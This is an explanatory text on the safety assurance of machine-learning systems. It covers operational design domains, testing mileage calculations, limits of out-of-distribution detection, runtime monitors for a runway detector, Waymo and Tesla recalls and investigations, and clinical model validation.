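Developers can deal with known hazards by improving the system or by excluding the conditions that cause them from the operational design domain (ODD). Testing can uncover unknown scenarios. But developers can't count the hazards that remain undiscovered, so they have to argue from indirect evidence that few are left.

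### A box with 16,384 corners

The ODD in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* covers 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power. The model receives 25 readings of each, taken twice a second during take-off. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, such as 0 and 90 metres per second for speed. Together, these limits form a 14-dimensional box with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 corners, just as limits on two parameters would form a rectangle with four.

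At each corner of the box, every parameter is at one of its limits. Many of these combinations are rare, and some are probably impossible in flight. Cutting each of the 14 ranges in half divides the box into 16,384 compartments, one for each corner. The test set had 2,110 samples, so at least 14,274 compartments contain none. The number is probably higher, because take-offs resemble each other and many samples would fall in the same compartment.

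The developers calculated that 1,811 samples were enough to estimate the average error to within 5% of its value with 99% confidence. The measured average was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, well below the required 3%. This average and its margin of error apply to take-offs like those in the test set. A large error under a rare combination of conditions would hardly change the average.

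The developers allow for this by narrowing the ODD where data are thin or the model performs poorly. A rule might reject any input in which parameter 1 is below one value while parameter 10 is above another, which cuts a corner off the box. If an input breaks a rule, the software marks the estimated weight as invalid. However, someone has to find each bad corner before writing a rule for it. Even if only pairs of parameters matter, the 91 pairs give 364 combinations of high and low values to check. Triples give 2,912.

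### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues propose building the ODD from recorded operation instead. Their method turns each recorded state xᵢ into an "anchor" and gives every possible state x a closeness to that anchor:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ)

The sum runs over the parameters k. The closeness is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate that depends on the widths σᵢₖ. Anchors with near neighbours get larger widths than isolated ones, so a single stray record doesn't bring a large area into the domain. The method then combines all the anchors:

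α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If a state has a closeness of 0.6 to one anchor, 0.5 to another and almost 0 to the rest, its combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state is inside the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer holds back some records and chooses what share of them the ODD may wrongly exclude, for example 10%. If there are records of conditions that the ODD must exclude, the program shrinks the nearby anchors' widths until those records fall outside the ODD.

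A simpler method would use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. But if a helicopter's records included slow flight at low altitude and fast flight at high altitude, the hull would also include everything in between, even if no one had flown there. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after removing the records from one region. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, and the new method wrongly accepted 4.2%. That rate fell to 0.55% when the program also received records from the region, marked as forbidden.

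The method wrongly rejects many states in parts of the domain that the records seldom cover. The full test used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the collision-avoidance system, for which experts had specified a domain. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the experts' domain, but it accepted only 59% of the test points in that domain, and 46% for the horizontal part. The threshold was meant to exclude no more than 10% of states like those in the records, but the test points included many states unlike any of them.

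More parameters make the problem harder. In an artificial test with five parameters and sparse data, the overlap between the derived region and the true one was under 3% at a fixed threshold, where 100% is a perfect match. A different setting for the widths raised the overlap to as much as 59%. A developer who doesn't know the true domain can't use this comparison to choose a setting.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Their method finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. The resulting ODD includes dangerous conditions if pilots often flew in them, and it leaves out safe conditions that nobody recorded. The method replaces the experts' guess about where the system will operate with evidence of where it has operated. This evidence is useful for checking a written ODD, but someone still has to establish how well the system works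 in those conditions.

### Why testing cannot exhaust a domain

Suppose the operational design domain (ODD) of a road-sign reader lists twelve conditions, such as rain, sun angle and dirt on the lens, and divides each into five levels. There are 5¹² = 244,140,625 combinations. Testing each for one second would take almost eight years, and would cover each combination only once, with one sign on one road.

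Testers can instead make sure that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. Twelve conditions form 66 pairs, with 25 combinations of levels in each pair, or 1,650 in all. Each test covers 66 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. They would include rain with low sun, but they could easily miss a failure that requires rain, low sun and a dirty lens.

Another approach is to let traffic choose the conditions and count the failures. This avoids listing combinations, but severe failures are so rare that it takes an enormous amount of driving. If a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, the chance that it completes n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a record that would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

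(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation, known as the rule of three, to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

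Measuring a rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so under four million miles without one would show that a car's rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers. The distance required for deaths depends somewhat on the year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so the rule requires roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a death.

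ISO 21448 contains essentially the same formula as a rule for when to stop testing, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The system passes if the specified hazardous behaviour never occurs over the required distance. If it occurs once, the developer can't drive further and try to pass on a longer record, because second chances make an unsafe system more likely to pass. The test routes also have to cover the relevant scenarios, since driving 275 million miles on dry motorways wouldn't show how a car handles snow.

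A large fleet can now realistically cover a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles by September 2026. That total can't simply replace the 275 million in the calculation, which requires no fatalities and, as *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025) points out, no change in the system or the way people use it. Waymo has repeatedly updated its software and extended its service.

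The total also combines very different mileages from different cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the four-city total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, with 40.2% in Phoenix and 6.3% (about 10.8 million miles) in Austin. Even if the Austin miles had involved no deaths, the rule of three would exclude only death rates above 28 per 100 million miles, about 25 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Applying the Phoenix record to Austin requires an argument that the differences between the cities don't affect how the system performs.

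Railway safety standards pose a similar problem. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the strictest safety level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for each function. Demonstrating this through operation alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for one installation. Engineers show that conventional equipment meets such limits by reasoning from its design, but they can't do this for a learned system. Railways don't currently use AI for safety-critical functions.

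### Scores and thresholds

Since neither the written domain nor the tests cover everything, engineers add out-of-distribution detectors. These score how familiar each input looks and raise an alarm if the score is below a threshold. The earliest method for neural networks uses the probability that the network assigns to its chosen answer as the score. An input counts as familiar if that probability is 99%, but not if it is 40%. This method takes very little computation, but networks can assign high probabilities to wrong answers, as the attacks described earlier showed.

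*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes three other families. Density methods estimate how common similar inputs were in training. Distance methods measure how far the input is from the training examples, usually by comparing the network's internal activity. Reconstruction methods compress the input and rebuild it, on the assumption that a program trained on familiar inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

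Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for benchmarks, but anyone who uses the detector has to choose a threshold. A stricter one catches more of the unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more of the familiar ones.

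Garov and Chaudhuri judge that practical detectors work reasonably well on benchmarks, but note that many benchmarks draw their unfamiliar pictures from different classes or styles, which tends to separate them clearly from the familiar ones. A detector can do well on such a test and still fail to flag a familiar kind of road sign in unusual glare.

Many detectors are themselves learned systems, and nobody has mapped where they are reliable. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison partly because each would need its own ODD. The helicopter system's design also includes a type of learned detector that the aviation standard in preparation doesn't yet cover.

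### When a detector can be learned at all

More training data makes an ordinary classifier more accurate on inputs from the same source. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether it also makes a detector better. In their model, the inputs met in use are a mixture:

D = (1 − π) · D_in + π · D_out

D_in is the distribution of familiar inputs, D_out is the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Training uses examples only from D_in. Detection counts as learnable if a single training method, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every combination of D_in and D_out that the developer wants to allow for.

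Their first impossibility theorem covers cases where the two distributions can overlap. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in each of ten factories, and half of all readings in use come from a fault the detector has never seen. In the first factory the faulty readings all lie between 0 and 10, in the second between 10 and 20, and so on. The best rule in each factory rejects the right tenth of the range and is wrong on only 5% of readings. But the training data look the same in all ten factories, so the training method has no basis for choosing a different rule in each. Any single rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one factory, however many normal readings the method trains on.

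Fang and colleagues proved in a second theorem that detection can be impossible even without overlap, if the developer allows for every non-overlapping pair of distributions and chooses the detector from a class of limited flexibility (one with a finite VC dimension). For standard fully connected networks, they found that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so meeting it offers little reassurance in practice. The same theory is more encouraging for images whose classes and styles clearly differ from those in training. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

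Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the second result by removing the restriction on the detector's flexibility. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang's group that detection is learnable whenever a class of rules simple enough for ordinary learning contains a perfect detector. Suppose the only unfamiliar reading is one exact number that never occurs in normal operation. A perfect detector rejects only that number. But any finite set of normal readings leaves infinitely many numbers that haven't occurred, so a learner can't tell which one to reject, and a detector that rejected them all would reject nearly every future normal reading.

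Researchers have proved that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no training method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 0.99%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 1%, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than having no detector.

The more hopeful results come from adding assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between learning with a number of examples fixed in advance and learning in which the program has to keep collecting examples until it has enough:

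| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Can a detector learn? | Can developers fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly within known limits | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
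| They never overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | No, with two or more parameters | No |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a continuous density | Yes | No |

For the second row, if every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

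Filling that region can take impossibly many examples. On a line of length 1, with τ equal to 0.1, five well-placed examples are enough. A 14-dimensional box with sides of length 1, like the helicopter's parameters after scaling, would need at least 1.7 × 10¹⁴. Real flights occupy only a small part of the box, which reduces the number, but finding out by how much requires studying the data. A developer also has to know τ, which depends on inputs that nobody has collected. The assumption is reasonable for telling road signs from pictures of cats, but much less so for a new hospital's stain or a slightly altered stop sign.

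### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Take a detector that catches 95% of inputs from outside the domain and wrongly flags 5% of those inside it. If 1% of inputs are outside, then out of 100,000 inputs:

- 1,000 are outside, and the detector flags 950 of them.
- 99,000 are inside, and the detector flags 4,950 of them.

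Only 950 of the 5,900 alarms (16%) are correct. If 10% of inputs were outside the domain, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. With only 1% of inputs outside, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%, without missing any more unfamiliar inputs, for half its alarms to be correct.

The AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with these error rates has an AUC of 0.99. That would look almost perfect in a benchmark table, even though five out of six of the detector's alarms would be false.

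The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the alarm triggers. A program that sorts photographs can send the flagged ones to a person. A car that checks ten pictures a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a driver would soon ignore the alarms. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, which works well if false alarms occur independently. But consecutive pictures are nearly the same, so a harmless shadow that sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again.

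### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Unfamiliar inputs are a poor proxy for errors, as Guérin and colleagues objected. Dario and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of monitor on the runway-finding network by the errors each caught.

The first monitor checked the operational design domain (ODD), using the aircraft's position and angles to determine whether it was inside the approach cone. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected unfamiliar images, those with a value that was extreme compared with the training set. The third recorded the ranges of values in a late layer of the network when it correctly found runways in the training data, and raised an alarm when new values fell outside those ranges.

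The percentages in the first three columns of results are shares of all the test pictures, of which the network got 20.2% wrong:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors as a share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
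| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Each monitor missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and all three together missed about half. About 20% of pictures rejected at random would have been errors. The ODD monitor and the monitor for unfamiliar pictures did so little better than this that the difference could be due to chance. Only the monitor that tracked the network was clearly better than random rejection at picking out errors.

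Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the number of errors they caught together was close to the sum of what each caught separately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because monitors that rejected pictures at random would also catch largely different errors. Together the three monitors rejected 41% of the pictures and caught 9.7 of the 20.2 percentage points of errors. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 8.2.

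The monitor for unfamiliar pictures also shows that a threshold can reject a larger share of pictures in use than in training. Even if it cut off the most extreme 1% at each end of all four properties, it would reject at most 8% of the training pictures, but it rejected 19% of the test pictures, which showed different runways.

The team then damaged the test pictures with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness, at three strengths each. The written ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor couldn't respond to it, because the dataset contained no weather information and the monitor checked only the cone. An aircraft could therefore leave its written domain without the domain monitor noticing. The other two monitors had very different results depending on the damage (again as shares of all pictures):

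| Damage | Network wrong | Unfamiliar-picture monitor: errors missed | Unfamiliar-picture monitor: correct answers rejected | Network-activity monitor: errors missed | Network-activity monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
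| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

In strong fog, the network still located the runway correctly in about 71% of pictures, but the monitor for unfamiliar pictures rejected nearly all of them. With noise, the monitor missed no errors because it rejected virtually every picture. It did badly on frosted blur, letting through about 85% of the errors at medium strength, probably because this blur changes the four measured properties less.

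By contrast, the network-activity monitor was the most selective on undamaged pictures but missed about 94% of the errors under strong noise. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's own processing, which the noise also disturbs. They suggest first removing clearly abnormal pictures, then using this monitor on the rest.

These monitors were deliberately simple, and a better one might separate errors from correct answers more sharply. It could also use information the study left out, such as whether the runway jumps between consecutive pictures. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* suggests using certificates in a similar way, with a slower method or a person taking over when the certified distance is too small. This would catch answers that small changes to the input can alter, but it would miss wrong answers that stay the same under those changes.

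A system that rejects 41% of ordinary landing pictures would often leave the pilot without its help, and it would still pass on an error in about one picture in ten. Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

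## What road vehicles and hospital models show in use

The runway monitors ran on synthetic pictures, so their mistakes put nobody at risk. Driverless taxis and hospital software operate around people, and when they fail, a regulator, a school district or a researcher may record the failure. These records include failures that developers hadn't found in testing, but they seldom include the successes needed to calculate a failure rate.

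### Waymo's recalls

If Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, decides that its taxis' driving software has a safety defect, it has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns all the cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or changing where they may drive. Four of its recalls, all filed within twelve months, concern fairly ordinary hazards:

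| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling them to stop | Software update, complete before the filing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but didn't stop | Restrictions on roads at risk of flooding |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
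| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving, final remedy in development |

In the first case, the cars had already stopped or were stopping for the bus. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software also has features that keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car on. The features had not caused this behaviour before that release. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the corrected software reached the last car on 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

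The buses and their signals were the same as before, so this wasn't a distribution shift. In Pai's formula for the probability of failure, the environment had not changed, but the update had changed which inputs the system got wrong. Millions of miles driven before August 2025 would have provided no evidence about this behaviour.

The flood case began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable "and proceeded at reduced speed", which was the wrong response. A runtime monitor can fail in the same way if nobody has worked out what the car should do after an alarm.

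On the same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), which the filing calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes. It still had no final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before a flood exposed it. Such restrictions also depend on knowing where the water will be, and a weather forecast would not show flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

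### Construction zones and closed lanes

The freeway failures came in three rounds, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first two. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into scheduled construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

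The third round began in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to the official filing for recall 26E086, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

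The next day, by Rivers's account, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It attributed them to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), though lane closures are routine on freeways. The same department had approved a wider ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, but the approval couldn't widen the range of conditions in which the cars drove reliably.

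The incidents came in clusters. Of the 24 in the June and November filings, 15 happened on three days. Eight incidents in 37 days is an average of 0.22 a day. At that rate, if incidents were independent, three or more would fall on the same day only about once in 700 days. The likely explanation is that the cars run much the same software, so if one misjudges a closure, the next probably will too, whereas human drivers vary more in the mistakes they make.

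Clustering also makes a large mileage less informative about rare situations than the same number of independent miles would be. The sample-size formulas described earlier assume independent trials, but a hundred Waymo cars passing the same set of cones are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

### Whether a learned part failed

The filings don't establish that machine learning failures caused these recalls. The June filing attributes the incidents to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", and doesn't divide them between the two causes. In its acknowledgement of that recall, NHTSA lists the faulty component only as self-driving software.

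A car could enter a closed lane because its neural network missed the cones, because its planning program gave the cones too little weight compared with a truck in the next lane, or because its map didn't show the closure. The first would be an error by a learned component, while the second might come from a number that an engineer chose by hand. More training pictures of cones would help only with the first.

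The school-bus filing is more specific than most because it traces the fault to a new prediction method interacting with an older feature. A learned part was probably involved, since prediction in self-driving cars usually relies on learned models, but the filing doesn't confirm this. Another recall, which Waymo filed together with the one on closed lanes, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The car may have recognised the officer's signal but failed to remember it.

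### School buses after the update

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall in December 2025, it considered its software fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete.

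The update therefore didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. If there had been, for example, 20 incidents in the eight weeks before and 30 in the fifty weeks after, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. Holidays, the size of the fleet and the number of school buses it met would also affect the rate. Nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rates, because NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March.

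The later incidents may not share a cause with the earlier ones either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear morning in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

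The software had stopped and asked a person, which is roughly what engineers want from a system near the limit of its competence, but the person gave the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop, so the mistake wasn't unique to machines. An incident like this belongs in NHTSA's count, but it is evidence about how Waymo divides work between software and people, and only weak evidence about the limits of a neural network.

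Whether anyone records such an incident depends partly on where it happens. The Austin bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, but these figures don't establish that the cars behave worse in Austin. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations and recorded none. Counts also differ between sources for the same city. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny could find no explanation for the difference from 19.

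### Tesla's system in glare and fog

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo can close a road to its whole fleet in an afternoon, whereas FSD depends on each driver to notice when conditions become too difficult.

Tesla's FSD perceives the road only through cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and introduced a runtime monitor, a program that is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into crashes in which the monitor might have failed, and published its first findings in March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. It had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed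 to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres every second, so a warning that late is of little use.

NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Poor visibility may have disabled the system and its safeguard at the same time, as heavy noise did in the runway experiments.

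Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported as a result.

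The investigation then moved to its second stage, an engineering analysis. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which conditions of poor visibility the system cannot recognise at all. These questions concern the reliable region of a system available on an estimated 2.4 million cars.

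In the letter, NHTSA also requests the monthly mileage driven with FSD on. That would help, but calculating a crash rate for fog and glare requires the mileage driven in those conditions. Suppose FSD had covered a billion miles. If one mile in a thousand had dangerously poor visibility, nine crashes would mean one every 111,000 such miles. If it was one mile in a hundred, the rate would be a tenth as high. The rate also depends on which crashes are counted. NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was active at any point in the 15 seconds before it began, because a driver who takes over a second before a crash has not really been driving.

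### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Waymo answers concerns about its recalls with its crash record. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Loupia's article on the fleet's mileage also reports Waymo's estimate of 841 avoided injuries. Comparisons like these start from a simple ratio:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile) / (human crashes per mile)

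The human crash rate is the hard part of the comparison to estimate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates. It adjusts for injury crashes that people never report and for the streets where the taxis do most of their driving. It found that the taxis' rate of crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse was 85% lower than the human rate, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 99%.

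The margin of error is wide because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 13 such crashes over some distance and the cars had two, the reduction would be 85%. But a fleet that should expect as many as seven crashes over that distance could have only two by luck, and its true reduction would be below 50%. Even the low end of the published range is a substantial improvement.

Some critics object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with few safety features. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) addressed the age of the cars in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, using insurance claims from the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Waymo's claim rates were still 86% and 90% lower than those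 of human drivers in recent car models. Waymo employees took part in both studies, so a replication by independent researchers would be valuable.

The record may also be a limited guide to future performance, because an update can introduce a new kind of failure, as the school-bus defect shows. The 56.7-million-mile comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and two of the four recalls involved problems on freeways.

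A company can have a low crash rate and still have to recall its software, because the rate counts only collisions. None of the 24 freeway incidents or the 12 bus citations involved a collision, so none of them counted toward Waymo's crash rate. The rate also includes crashes whether or not a person could have avoided them. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The published rates are fairly strong evidence that riding in these taxis on city streets is safer than being driven by an average person, but they are not evidence that the software can handle a lane closure.

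### Hospital models at new sites

Medical researchers can often calculate a model's error rate because hospitals keep records of all their patients, including those for whom the model was right. A team can run the model on all of these records and count the false positives and false negatives.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on chest X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. They had about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the model on X-rays from the first two sources. On unseen X-rays from those sources, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random pneumonia case above a random other case) was 0.931. On the Indiana X-rays, its AUC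 was 0.815.

Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai pictures but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so about 92% of all the pneumonia cases in the combined collection were from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other pictures. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture would have an AUC of

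0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86

The team measured 0.861 for such a ranking. They also trained a network to identify a picture's source, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Differences in equipment and in the markers that technicians place beside the patient may reveal the source.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team selected pictures so that pneumonia was equally common at both training sites. The resulting network did about as well in Indiana as on pictures from the training sites. When the team made pneumonia ten times as common at one site, the score on pictures from the training sites rose but the score in Indiana did not. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than any of the vehicle records. The Indiana score is imprecise, because only about 1% of the 3,807 pictures from there showed pneumonia. The tumour detector tested on data from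 new hospitals in 2026 showed that the problem persisted after the networks of 2018.

The Epic sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers published a large test of it. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, which sells patient-record software, had fitted the model to data from three health systems to predict which patients would develop sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

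At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a reasonable point about the threshold, but changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC.

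Part of the gap may come from the model's inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the AUC fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Some of the model's apparent skill therefore came from the doctors, whose tests and prescriptions were among its inputs. Ross (2022) reported in *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms* that Epic had revised the model to depend less on antibiotic orders and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

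Once doctors act on a model's alerts, its track record becomes harder to interpret. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the patient's file will show an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. A useful model can therefore appear to get worse after a hospital adopts it. Tests on old records avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the alerts would have helped.

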